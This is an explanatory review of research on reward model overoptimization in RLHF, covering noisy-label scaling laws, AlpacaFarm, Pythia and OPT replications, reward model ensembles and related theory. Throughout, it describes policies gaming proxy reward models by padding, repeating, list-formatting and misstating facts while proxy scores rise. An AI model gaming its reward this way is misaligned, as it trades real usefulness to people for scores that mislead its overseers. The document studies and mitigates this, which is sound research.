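With noisy labels, the square-root-of-logarithm curve still fit well, though less closely. For best-of-*n* with the smallest proxy, the share of variation it explained fell from 99.2% to 95.1%, slightly below the 95.4% explained by a plain logarithm. For the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy, the share fell from 98.9% to 96.3%. For the 4-billion-parameter proxy, tested only with deterministic labels, it was 97.2%. Growth in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$ or $M$ fit much worse in every setting. Growth was therefore still slow under noise, but the two logarithmic formulas were harder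 to tell apart.

The proof explains why noise need not change the form of the law. It treats the gold scores as independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses as relevant to any given prompt. Since optimization can do no better than pick the best of the at most $2M$ responses in the dataset, the average gain $\Delta$ can't exceed the expected value of $Z$, the largest advantage over the mean among the relevant ones, or zero if none is above the mean. For any positive $t$,

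$$e^{t\Delta} \le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big] \le (1 + 2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

The second step replaces the largest term by the sum of all the terms. Taking logarithms, dividing by $t$ and choosing the best $t$ gives

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}.$$

If every response is relevant, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises this ceiling only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. The argument does not depend on the labels being accurate, so the ceiling is the same for deterministic and sampled labels.

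Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to the ceiling by constructing a dataset that compares every pair of responses in a small set. With 300,000 comparisons, the set can contain 774 responses, each compared 773 times. Deterministic labels give the full ranking. With sampled labels, one can rank the responses by their share of wins, which has a standard error of at most 1.8 percentage points. As the set grows, the loss from ranking mistakes shrinks to zero. The rate depends on the noise relative to the spread of the gold scores, so the unit of the scores affects how much data is needed before the law holds. Because the set contains about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses instead of $2M$, the guaranteed gain for large datasets is lower than the ceiling by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$.

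The experiment differs from this construction because each response appeared in only one comparison and the test prompts were new. The proxy could therefore average out noise only by generalizing across similar responses, a process that the proof models only through the fraction $p$. The gold scores also weren't quite normally distributed, with a longer tail of low scores on all four test prompts that the researchers examined. The fits are good evidence that gains grow slowly with more data, but weaker evidence that the proof correctly explains why.

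Aouad and colleagues also did not train a policy. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed pool of 8,192 responses for each of 128 test prompts, which limits best-of-*n* to about 8 nats. If the gold score under a well-trained proxy is still rising at that point, the recorded peak is only the end of the available range. Reinforcement learning can also produce responses that would almost never appear in such a pool, and a proxy is most likely to be wrong on those responses. The researchers propose testing the law next with policy training and human preferences.

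## Open replications from 2023

OpenAI ran its experiment on GPT-3-series models and a reward model that nobody outside the company could download. In 2023, a Stanford group released AlpacaFarm, a simulator of human feedback, along with a reward model trained on human comparisons. Later that year, a group from Cambridge and University College London used that reward model as the gold model to repeat the OpenAI experiment with small open models.

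### AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted to let researchers develop training methods in simulation and pay for human labels only at the end. They split 42,000 instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, into 10,000 for supervised fine-tuning, 10,000 for preference labels, 20,000 as prompts for reinforcement learning and 2,000 for validation. Their policies and proxies all started from LLaMA 7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model.

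Dubois and colleagues simulated human labelers with a pool of 13 generative judges, which are language models that state a preference instead of giving a score. Five ran on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The judges differed in their prompts and worked examples, and one was instructed to favor long answers and another to favor short ones. For training data, the researchers also replaced half of all labels with coin flips. Half of those flips matched the original label by chance, so 25% of all labels were reversed.

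In *AlpacaFarm*, 1,000 comparisons cost $300 with crowdworkers and $12 with the simulated pool of judges, a 25-fold saving. Replacing half the pool's labels with coin flips, which cost nothing, brought the price down to $6, hence the "50x" in the preprint's abstract. (The conference version gives 45x.) Without the saving from coin flips, the 192,000 comparisons estimated earlier for a set of precise curves would cost about $58,000 with crowdworkers and about $2,300 with the simulated pool. The crowdworkers were far cheaper than WebGPT's labelers because they judged short answers, usually in under a minute, and had no references to check.

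The simulated pool agreed with the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). A single GPT-4 prompt agreed at least as often. Dubois and colleagues still preferred the pool because it reproduced the overoptimization they saw with human labels. When they optimized policies against reward models trained on either human labels or the pool's noisy labels, the win rate against Davinci003 rose and then fell as proxy scores increased. With labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, which always gave the same verdict on the same pair, the win rate did not fall, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, although people had ranked PPO higher.

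Further tests showed that most of the decline came from the reversed labels. Best-of-*n* kept improving when the researchers used all 13 judges without reversing any labels, and it declined when they used the single GPT-4 prompt with reversals. They tried reversing 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of labels, and chose 25% because it was the lowest of these rates that produced overoptimization. The simulation is therefore not evidence that a human level of noise is enough to cause the effect, since they set the noise to produce it. Their measure of inconsistency, the average disagreement between one annotation and a majority vote, was 0.35 for people, 0.26 for the pool without reversals and 0.43 for the pool with them. The decline under human labels doesn't depend on the chosen reversal rate and is the stronger evidence.

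To check the AlpacaFarm simulator as a whole, Dubois and colleagues compared its ranking of eleven systems with people's ranking. The rank correlation was 0.98, or 0.94 counting only the systems they had trained themselves. But the best settings differed, with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.02 for human labels and 0.002 in simulation, partly because the proxies' scores had different scales. AlpacaFarm is thus better suited to comparing methods than to deciding when to stop optimizing.

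The noisy pool also wasn't a good source of labels for training a finished model. In human evaluations, the PPO policy trained on its labels won 43% of comparisons against Davinci003, no better than the model it started from (44%). A PPO policy trained on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt won 50%, and one trained on human labels won 55%.

Gold-model experiments adopted a by-product of AlpacaFarm, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. Dubois and colleagues released it after paying crowdworkers about $3,000 to label the 10,000 preference instructions, which they did to validate the simulator. Unlike the pool of judges, the reward model gives every response a numerical score. It is also a proxy for human preferences. Dubois and colleagues had found that people judged policies to be worse when they were optimized too far against reward models trained on these human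 labels.

### The Pythia pipeline

Coste and colleagues used this reward model as their gold model in October 2023. For the rest of their pipeline, they used Pythia, a family of open language models in many sizes.

The policy was the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. To make the proxies, the researchers took Pythia models with 14 million, 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters and replaced the output layer, which holds about half of the smallest model's parameters. The resulting proxies had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

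The researchers first used supervised learning to fine-tune the policy and proxies on AlpacaFarm's 10,000 demonstrations, written by Davinci003. The policy then generated two answers to each of about 46,000 instructions, and the gold model scored them. The researchers trained each proxy for five passes over the resulting labels, either clean or with 25% reversed.

The trained proxies picked the preferred answer in 60% to 75% of validation pairs. How good that is depends on whether the validation labels were clean. If a quarter of the labels were reversed, even a perfect copy of the gold model would score 75%, and a proxy that agreed with the gold model on 80% of pairs would score 65%.

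The researchers ran best-of-*n* up to *n* = 12,500 and PPO for 3,000 steps. They extended PPO to 6,000 steps with the largest proxy because the policy changed more slowly under it. The gold model scored the saved outputs only after training, so it did not have to share memory with the other models.

Their samples show what overoptimization looks like in this setting. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the PPO policy trained against a single proxy gives the right one, then repeats over and over that it is a major hub for a variety of airlines. The best-of-12,500 answer is one sentence that also gives the right airport but adds an unrequested detail about a direct flight from San Francisco.

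The appendix to Coste and colleagues' paper compares their results with those of Gao and colleagues. Coste and colleagues varied the proxy's size and the amount of data for best-of-*n*, but only the amount of data for PPO. The gold score followed similar trends in both cases. The reproduction was qualitative, as they compared the shapes of the curves and did not estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The best-of-*n* curves also come from the noisy labels.

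In the OpenAI paper, Gao and colleagues suspected that proxies with equal validation loss would hold up equally well under optimization. A result from Coste and colleagues casts some doubt on this. They trained five 44-million-parameter proxies on identical clean labels, changing only the random seed. The proxy with the highest loss did not overoptimize under best-of-*n*, while others with lower losses did. The differences in loss were small, so there could still be a relationship across a wider range, but the result does mean that validation loss is a poor guide to how a particular proxy will behave, and that a curve from a single proxy can be misleading.

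### The public code and its users

The repository *llm_optimization* contains code for every stage, from supervised fine-tuning to PPO. It also links to the fine-tuned policy, the 70-million-parameter base model for the proxy reward models, the gold-labeled preference pairs and the pool of gold-scored responses for best-of-*n*. Users have to get the gold model from AlpacaFarm.

The response pool saves the most work. Someone with a new idea for training proxies can train one on the released pairs, score the released responses with it, and read off the gold score for any *n* up to 12,500, without running the policy or the gold model. However, everyone who does this shares the same prompts, policy and gold model, including any peculiarities they have.

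Later work has reused these parts in different combinations. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) kept the gold model and the instructions, switched to a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy, and ran PPO for 6,000 steps, mostly with eight random seeds per setting. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) kept Pythia and the AlpacaFarm data but used a public OpenAssistant reward model for its gold scores. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) trained a new gold model from Llama 3 8B, partly on 20,000 AlpacaFarm pairs labeled by GPT-4.

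In November 2026, *PORT* (2026) still used the AlpacaFarm setup to compare methods for training LLaMA 2 7B and Qwen3 4B on preference pairs with 30% of the labels reversed. It reports both gold scores and win rates judged by a GPT model, which helps reveal whether a method does well only on the gold model's scores.

Researchers can also get gold-style scores without running a large model. The dataset *alpaca_human_preference_gold* adds two reward scores to each of 9,691 human comparisons from AlpacaFarm. This lets researchers check how often the scores agree with people, but the dataset's card does not identify the model that produced the scores. If it was AlpacaFarm's own reward model, the agreement will be inflated, because that model was trained on human labels of this kind. By contrast, *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) specifies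 the exact version of each of the three open reward models it used, and publishes its scores and analysis code.

### The OPT version and newer testbeds

The first replications used a LLaMA gold model and Pythia proxies. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used only models from OPT, another open family from Meta. Their policy and proxy had 1.3 billion parameters each, and their gold model had 6.7 billion. They used AlpacaFarm's code and data, with 25% label noise, and ran PPO for 15 epochs to optimize heavily. They built the testbed to try a reward model ensemble that needs less compute, but their baseline run with a single proxy is also a replication. Averaged over three seeds, its gold score rose and then fell.

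Ahmed and colleagues describe their training pairs only as a noisy variant of the Alpaca data and do not say whether the gold model labeled them. If it did not, the gold model is an independent scorer, like the held-out reward models in earlier checks, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores also includes any disagreement between the gold model and whatever produced the labels.

By 2026, open testbeds had surpassed OpenAI's original in some respects. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model more than ten times the size of OpenAI's and three times as many comparisons. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) tests combinations of policies and proxies from three model families, and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) replaces the scoring models with generative judges.

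| Testbed | Gold evaluator | Proxies | Policy | Comparisons | Labels | Optimizer and largest KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2022 | InstructGPT reward model, 6B | GPT-3 series, 3M to 3B | GPT-3 series, 1.2B and 6B | 100,000 | Deterministic | Best-of-60,000, 10 nats; PPO |
| Dubois and colleagues, 2023 | 13 generative judges | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 7B | About 10,000 | Judges' choices, 25% reversed | Best-of-1,024, 5.9 nats; PPO |
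| Coste and colleagues, 2023 | AlpacaFarm human-preference model, 7B | Pythia, 7M, 44M and 1.3B | Pythia 1.4B | About 46,000 | Deterministic, or 25% reversed | Best-of-12,500, 8.4 nats; PPO, plotted to 150 |
| Ahmed and colleagues, 2024 | OPT 6.7B | OPT 1.3B | OPT 1.3B | AlpacaFarm pairs | 25% noise | PPO |
| Aouad and colleagues, 2026 | Llama-3.3-Nemotron 70B | Qwen3, 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B | Qwen3 4B | 600 to 300,000 | Deterministic, or Bradley–Terry sampling | Best-of-8,192, 8.0 nats; reweighting |
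| *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, 2026 | Two Skywork-Reward-V2 models, 8B each | Three model families | Three model families | 5,000 to 80,000 | Gold ordering, only pairs the gold score separates | Policy training |

(M and B stand for millions and billions of parameters. The PPO figure of 150 depends on the squared estimator discussed earlier.)

### What reproduces and what varies

Experiments have found that the gold score rises and then falls with GPT-3, Pythia and OPT policies, and with gold models from both the proxy's own family and a different one. Human evaluations in AlpacaFarm show the same pattern for LLaMA, so it is unlikely to be specific to OpenAI's models.

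The position of the peak varies much more between studies. In AlpacaFarm, the best *n* was around 16, a KL divergence of only 1.8 nats, and PPO peaked after 40 to 80 of its 390 steps, or about one to two passes over the prompts. Coste and colleagues, using clean labels, had trouble finding any decline in best-of-*n* up to 8.4 nats.

The amount of usable data probably explains part of this. By the rough calculation given earlier, reversing a quarter of the labels means that detecting a weak preference takes about four times as many comparisons. AlpacaFarm's 10,000 noisy comparisons would then be equivalent to about 2,500 clean ones, not far above the 2,000 at which OpenAI's proxies first became useful. The 46,000 noisy comparisons of Coste and colleagues would be equivalent to about 11,500. The PPO runs on two datasets in the paper on behavior-supported regularization also fit this explanation.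 On AlpacaFarm, the smaller dataset, the proxy was less accurate and overoptimization began earlier.

But data can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's proxies had 90,000 clean training labels and still showed a clear decline under best-of-*n*. OpenAI sampled further, to 10 nats, but it also used different models, prompts and proxy sizes, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these differences mattered.

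How the gold score changes after its peak depends partly on the optimizer. Best-of-*n* can only choose among answers generated by the initial policy, so the text stays fluent and the gold score tends to decline gradually. PPO can produce text that the initial policy would almost never generate, such as the endless description of the Seattle airport. A PPO curve that levels off is harder to interpret, because the KL penalty may have stopped the policy from moving or the run may have ended too early. With the 1.3-billion-parameter proxy, Coste and colleagues saw clearer differences between single proxies and ensembles after 6,000 steps than after 3,000. Averaging over proxies can also flatten a curve if only some of them are overoptimized.

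### Small proxies and short answers

Three proxy sizes are too few to test OpenAI's finding that the coefficients change with the logarithm of the parameter count. Coste and colleagues ran most of their experiments with the 44-million-parameter proxy, which is about 160 times smaller than the gold model. A proxy this small may fail because its language ability is too weak to interpret the answer, whereas a large one may interpret the answer correctly and still have learned the wrong preference. A remedy for the first kind of error may not work on the second. The 1.3-billion-parameter proxy is closer to what developers use, but the policy moved most slowly when optimized against it.

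The answers in these testbeds are short. Coste et al. and Ahmed et al. capped them at 256 tokens, and Dubois et al. at 300. In AlpacaFarm, answers averaged 278 characters after supervised fine-tuning and 570 with best-of-16. A policy that raises its proxy score by writing longer answers soon reaches the cap. One PPO sample from the Pythia testbed, an analogy for cloud computing, repeats itself until it breaks off mid-sentence. Without a cap, such padding might have lowered the gold score further, or at a different KL.

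Short answers also distort the KL scale, because the usual formula for best-of-*n* overestimates the KL divergence when many answers are identical. One of the instructions is a question about which shape has five sides and five angles, and a pool of 12,500 answers to it will contain many exact duplicates.

The heights of the curves are also hard to compare. Gao and colleagues measured gains in standard deviations of their gold model's scores, Dubois and colleagues measured win rates, and other gold models have their own units. Comparisons within one testbed avoid these problems, which is why most later studies use the open versions to rank methods rather than to re-estimate OpenAI's coefficients.

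## Reward model ensembles, 2023 to 2026

A reward model ensemble combines the scores of several reward models into one reward. If the models make different mistakes, a response that one of them overrates should get ordinary scores from the others. In the 2022 online discussion, one of the OpenAI authors doubted that models differing only in the split or order of their training data would help much. Coste and colleagues tested almost exactly that kind of ensemble in October 2023 and found large gains. Two months later, a Google group reported that ensembles helped but that some errors remained because every model in the ensemble made them.

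### Three ways to combine scores

Let $r_1, \dots, r_k$ be the scores that $k$ proxies give to the same response, and $\bar r$ their average. Coste and colleagues compared three rewards:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \bar r, \qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i - \bar r)^2.$$

The minimum and the variance penalty are both conservative because they score a response below its average when the ensemble members disagree. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much the variance penalty lowers the score for a given amount of disagreement.

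Suppose five proxies score two answers, and the fifth proxy greatly overrates the padded one.

| Answer | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty, $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Padded | 0.4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 4.4 | 1.2 | 0.3 | −0.08 |

Averaging ranks the padded answer higher because a single score of 4.4 outweighs four low ones. Both conservative rules rank the sound answer higher. If the fifth proxy had given the padded answer 2.4 instead, that answer's mean would have been 0.8, and averaging would have ranked the sound answer higher too. Averaging compensates for moderate errors, but an optimizer can still exploit extreme ones.

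The minimum has the opposite weakness, since one unfairly low score can make a good response lose. If the fifth proxy gave the sound answer 0.1, the padded answer would win under the minimum. The variance penalty would still favor the sound answer, by 0.75 to −0.08. But the right coefficient $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean and quadruples the variance, so a $\lambda$ that suits one set of proxies may be too strong for another.

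The minimum also requires the members to have the same zero point for each prompt, which training on comparisons doesn't provide. If one proxy happens to score every response to a prompt 5 points below the others, it alone decides the minimum. The Google study, *Helping or Herding?*, deals with this by adding a small term to the loss for each pair,

$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l)\big)^2, \qquad \eta = 0.01,$$

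which pulls the average of the two scores toward zero.

### Results with a gold model

Coste and colleagues used the Pythia pipeline and usually trained five proxies on the same labels. The proxies differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training data. The researchers didn't split the data among the proxies, because proxies trained on less data were worse.

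In the best-of-*n* experiments with 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles' final gold scores were about 30% higher than the average for single proxies when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were reversed. The researchers saw no overoptimization under either conservative rule up to *n* = 12,500, but the mean rule overoptimized when the labels were noisy.

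A percentage gain in gold score is hard to interpret because it depends on where the scale's zero is and how far the single proxies have already declined. Coste and colleagues also compared gold scores prompt by prompt. With noisy labels, the ensembles beat the single proxies 58% of the time, and the three rules were within a percentage point of one another. The 75% gain therefore corresponds to a fairly modest win rate, and the mean rule had lost little by the end despite its decline. The advantage was larger with 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, where the mean rule won 72% of the time and the variance penalty won 74%.

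With PPO and no KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2. Coste and colleagues extended one set of noisy-label runs from 3,000 to 10,000 steps with the small penalty, and the ensembles' gold scores held steady.

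They also tracked how much the five proxies disagreed about the policy's responses during PPO. Under the mean rule with clean labels, the variance between the proxies' scores almost tripled. With noisy labels, it started much higher and grew by a factor of about 2.5 under the mean rule, but by only about 20% under the variance penalty. The policy trained with the mean rule therefore moved toward responses that some proxies scored much higher than others, as expected if it was exploiting individual proxies' errors.

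Ensembles of four reward models were noticeably better than ensembles of three, and a fifth member added little. Coste and colleagues argue that ensembling improves a reward model with little extra compute, since it only requires fine-tuning several copies of an existing model, whereas a larger proxy requires a larger pretrained model. Ensembling also combines well with larger proxies, since it still helped when the proxies were about as large as the policy.

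### Varying the pretraining

All the proxies in such an ensemble start from the same pretrained network, so they may share its errors. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues at Google tested this in *Helping or Herding?* by pretraining five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models of each size differed only in random seed, which determined their initial weights and which part of the pretraining text they saw. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times per task, producing 25 reward models for every size and task.

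They used these to build two kinds of five-member ensemble. Members of the first kind each came from a different pretraining run, while members of the second shared a pretraining run and differed only in their fine-tuning seed, much like the proxies of Coste and colleagues.

The researchers trained reward models for three tasks. They used human comparisons for Reddit summaries and helpful dialogue, and trained the news summary models to classify whether the source text supported a statement. They optimized policies with best-of-*n* (up to *n* = 64 for the Reddit summaries) and with PPO.

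The researchers had no gold model because people had supplied the preference labels, so they evaluated the policies with two other models. One was T5-XXL, a larger reward model fine-tuned on the same data as the smaller ones. The other was PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on those data. They prompted it to choose between two responses, presented each pair in both orders, and took the majority of its answers.

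The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but they often disagreed about which response was best in a larger set. When choosing among 16 Reddit summaries, two of the 3-billion-parameter models agreed on the best one 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run, and 40% of the time if they didn't.

Best-of-64 selection raised the reported average score from 0.67 to 2.88, as measured by the reward model used for selection. The gain was 89% as large when measured by models from the same pretraining run, and 76% as large when measured by models from other runs. Checking a reward model against another from the same pretraining run will therefore underestimate its errors.

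Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining did better in most comparisons. With best-of-64 selection on Reddit summaries, T5-XXL rated the selected summary above one from the initial policy 90.0% of the time for these ensembles, 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed in fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single reward model.

PPO moved the policies much further, and some overoptimized. The table shows T5-XXL's average score for the Reddit summaries under the mean rule, first at a KL coefficient of 0.03 and then at 0.01. The lower coefficient allows more optimization.

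| Reward model size | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | −0.46, then −1.78 | −0.46, then −1.31 | −0.34, then −0.82 |
| 770 million | 1.51, then 1.43 | 1.66, then 1.56 | 1.85, then 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 1.59, then 1.73 | 2.09, then 2.36 | 2.00, then 2.37 |

Reward model size mattered more here than the choice between a single model and an ensemble. With the smallest reward models, extra optimization lowered the score for the single model and both kinds of ensemble, although much less for the ensemble with varied pretraining. With the middle size, it raised the score only for that ensemble. With the largest, it raised all three scores, and the two kinds of ensemble ended up level.

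### Errors that every member made

The Google researchers also found that PPO made lists more common on the dialogue task. In the human preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were in list format. After PPO against an ensemble whose members had different pretraining, about 50% of the policy's answers were lists. The share was similar after PPO against three of the five members individually.

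The Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much text from the post. The labelers had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and PPO amplified both preferences far beyond anything in the data. For news summaries, where the reward was for factual support, the policies wrote shorter texts with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong. Varying the pretraining made little difference on this task, probably because all the reward models favored the same simple strategy.

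*Helping or Herding?* attributes these failures to how ensembles behave far from their training data. Near that data, models with different seeds disagree about the hard cases, which is a useful warning. Farther away, they can all extend the same pattern in the same direction. A conservative rule doesn't help there, because there is no disagreement to penalize.

### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

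In Coste and colleagues' experiments, any padding or lists that the gold model scored highly counted as improvements. Only the proxies' errors in imitating the gold model could lower the gold score. Such errors could come from too little data, too small a network or an unlucky random seed. Errors due to the seed differ between ensemble members, so an ensemble is well suited to removing them.

The larger gain with noisy labels seems to fit this explanation, but all five proxies learned from the same reversed labels, and averaging can't undo a mistake they all learned. So the gain probably came from labels that the proxies fitted differently depending on their seeds.

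The Google researchers counted mistakes in the human labels and misconceptions shared by all the reward models as errors, provided the evaluator could detect them. PaLM 2, which was not trained on the reward models' comparison data, revealed more overoptimization than T5-XXL, which was. Even with the 3-billion-parameter reward models, win rates judged by PaLM 2 fell at high KL, while T5-XXL's scores were still rising. How much an ensemble appears to help therefore depends on how much the evaluator has in common with the reward models in it.

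That can't be the whole explanation, because T5-XXL also showed declines with the smaller reward models. The training also differed. The Google group trained a separate policy for each KL coefficient, roughly until it stopped changing, while Coste and colleagues followed single runs for a fixed number of steps. The Google researchers note that a policy measured partway through training may have a lower reward than it could have reached at the same KL.

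The two groups also used different criteria. Coste and colleagues checked whether the gold score fell, while the Google group also counted changes in behavior that nothing in the labels justified. The sample answers of Coste and colleagues show that policies counted as successes in their experiment can still get facts wrong. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the PPO policy trained with the minimum rule puts Seattle–Tacoma 43 miles away, and the one trained with the variance penalty puts it about 70 miles east. The airport is about 14 miles south of the city center. The Google group relied on automatic evaluation and didn't ask people whether the list-formatted answers were worse, so some of those lists may have been improvements.

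Both studies found that ensembles beat single reward models and work best with a KL penalty, but they disagree about the best rule for combining members' scores. In the Google experiments, the mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse. One possible reason is that best-of-64 samples too few responses to find many that a single member wildly overrates, whereas best-of-12,500 samples enough. The conservative rules also did slightly better than the mean in the Google study with smaller reward models on Reddit summaries, where extreme errors should be more common.

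### Cheaper ensembles

A full ensemble of five keeps five reward models in memory during PPO and runs all of them on every response. Ahmed and colleagues reduced the memory and computation required with a multi-head reward model. One shared network processes the prompt and response, and three output layers, or heads, each convert its output into a score. Each head is a linear function with only a few thousand parameters, so three heads take hardly more memory than one. The reward is the minimum of the three scores.

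The choice of rule matters more here than in a full ensemble. If the shared network turns a response into a list of numbers $f$, and head $i$ computes $w_i \cdot f$, then the mean of the heads is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i w_i \cdot f = \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i w_i\Big) \cdot f,$$

which is again a single linear head. Once training is over, averaging gives nothing that one head with suitable weights couldn't. The minimum isn't linear. It lowers the reward when a response moves in a direction that the heads weight differently.

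In experiments with PPO, Ahmed and colleagues compared a single reward model with an ensemble of three and with a three-headed model. The multi-head model avoided most of the single model's decline in gold score and scored similarly to the full ensemble. It also took less compute to train, with one pass over the data instead of three for each ensemble member.

The comparison may slightly favor the multi-head model. The researchers limited both versions to three members, reasoning that earlier work had found no benefit from more, but Coste and colleagues had seen a clear improvement from three to four. The heads also share one network, so none of them can use information that the network fails to represent. Ahmed and colleagues mention an earlier study of summarization in which disagreement between such heads was only weakly related to their errors.

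LoRA also reduces the number of parameters an ensemble needs. It freezes a network and trains only small matrices added to it, so ensemble members can share the network and each have their own matrices. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) tested this approach on summarization with a gold model. Optimizing the ensemble's mean reward still led to considerable overoptimization, and an uncertainty penalty eliminated it, as Coste and colleagues had found for full ensembles. The penalized policy had a higher gold score but a lower proxy score. The penalty may discourage unfamiliar responses whether they are good or bad.

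### What averaging removes

Two theoretical papers from 2026 explain why ensembles help and where they stop helping. As in the earlier discussion of held-out reward models, write each member's score as $r_i = q + s + e_i$, where $q$ is the true quality, $s$ an error that all members share and $e_i$ an error of the member's own. If these errors are independent, then according to Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, the error of the mean has variance

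$$\operatorname{Var}(s) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(e)}{k},$$

while the average variance between the members' scores is $\frac{k-1}{k}\operatorname{Var}(e)$. The shared error appears only in the first expression. Averaging doesn't reduce it, and a variance penalty doesn't respond to it.

No other rule based on the scores alone can identify the shared error either. If a response were one point better and the shared error one point lower, every member's score would be unchanged. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence, such as a human judgment or a known correct answer.

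If the shared and individual errors each have a variance of 0.5, a single model's error has a variance of 1. An ensemble of five reduces this to 0.6, and adding more members can't reduce it below 0.5. For errors that are normally distributed or have similarly light tails, Afrin and Shihab prove that best-of-*n* overstates the quality of the selected response by at most $\sqrt{2v\log n}$ on average, where $v$ is the error variance. (The formula excludes any error that is the same for every response to a prompt, since it doesn't affect the selection.) For $n = 1{,}000$, the limit is 3.7 for the single model and 2.9 for the ensemble. The ensemble's limit reaches 3.7 at $n = 100{,}000$, so in this example the ensemble allows a hundred times as many samples for the same limit but doesn't eliminate overestimation.

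Afrin and Shihab also measured errors in real reward models. In one test, four models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because they measured the errors against another model, whose own mistakes would look like errors shared by all four. In a second test, on 120 grade-school math problems with 32 candidate answers each, averaging the scores of five models picked a correct answer 10% of the time, about 3 percentage points more often than a single model did on average. No other way of combining the scores was clearly better. Only 3% of the candidate answers were correct, so the test could not have detected small differences between methods.

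In December 2026, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved a result about the optimized policy itself. It concerns the ideal outcome of training with a KL penalty. With coefficient $\beta$, the best possible policy for a reward $r$ is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

so each response becomes more likely by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The proof first shows that if two bounded rewards differ little on the initial policy's responses, the policies that are optimal for them earn similar gold scores. It then treats the $k$ members as independent draws from a population of possible reward models, such as all the training runs that one procedure could produce. The mean of $k$ draws differs from the population average, $r^*$, by an amount that shrinks in proportion to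 $1/\sqrt{k}$.

The ensemble policy's gold score therefore approaches that of the policy optimized for $r^*$, at a rate of $1/\sqrt{k}$. The ensemble policy approaches the best policy possible at that KL coefficient if $r^*$ equals the gold reward, but if the population has a common bias, it approaches the optimal policy for the biased reward.

Developers can't use the theorem to work out how many members they need, because its worst-case constant is $e^{2m/\beta}/\beta$, where $m$ is the largest reward in absolute value. With $m = 3$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the constant is more than 300,000, far too large for a useful guarantee. The result also covers only the mean rule, and PPO policies fall well short of the ideal policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no experiments with ensembles.

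Which errors count as common bias depends on what the ensemble members share. In a hypothetical example, a reward model's error has a variance of 0.2 from its pretraining run and another 0.2 from its fine-tuning run, plus a fixed bias from the labels.

| Ensemble | Remaining variance, five members | Remaining variance, unlimited members | Bias from the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining, different fine-tuning | 0.24 | 0.20 | Unchanged |
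| Different pretraining and fine-tuning | 0.08 | 0 | Unchanged |

A single model has a variance of 0.40. Errors from pretraining are part of the common bias when the ensemble members share the same pretraining, but they average out when it varies. This matches the advantage that *Helping or Herding?* found for varied pretraining. The bias from the labels remains in both cases.

Ensemble members from different model families differ in more than their random seed, but their errors may still not be independent. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy optimized for the average judgment of four models from different families eventually became less accurate on math problems while its reward kept rising.

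## Variants of the setup, 2024 to 2026

In the original experiment, the gold model labels the initial policy's responses once, and a separate proxy learns from those labels and then stays fixed. In some later studies, the gold model labels new responses as the policy changes. In others, the policy learns directly from the preference pairs, or researchers write the proxy by hand and use the gold model only as the final scorer.

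### Repeated rounds

A proxy becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the responses in the proxy's training data. Researchers can counter this by pausing optimization, having the gold model label pairs of the current policy's responses, retraining the proxy and resuming. Gao and colleagues did not run this experiment, but they predicted its outcome from their reinforcement learning formula, $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$.

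They assumed that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same in every round, which means that a retrained proxy is as good near the current policy as the first proxy was near the initial one. They also assumed that distances, measured as the square root of the KL divergence, add up, so two rounds of 4 nats each cover a distance of 2 + 2 = 4 and end 16 nats from the initial policy. This second assumption fits their PPO runs, where the distance grew roughly in proportion to the number of updates.

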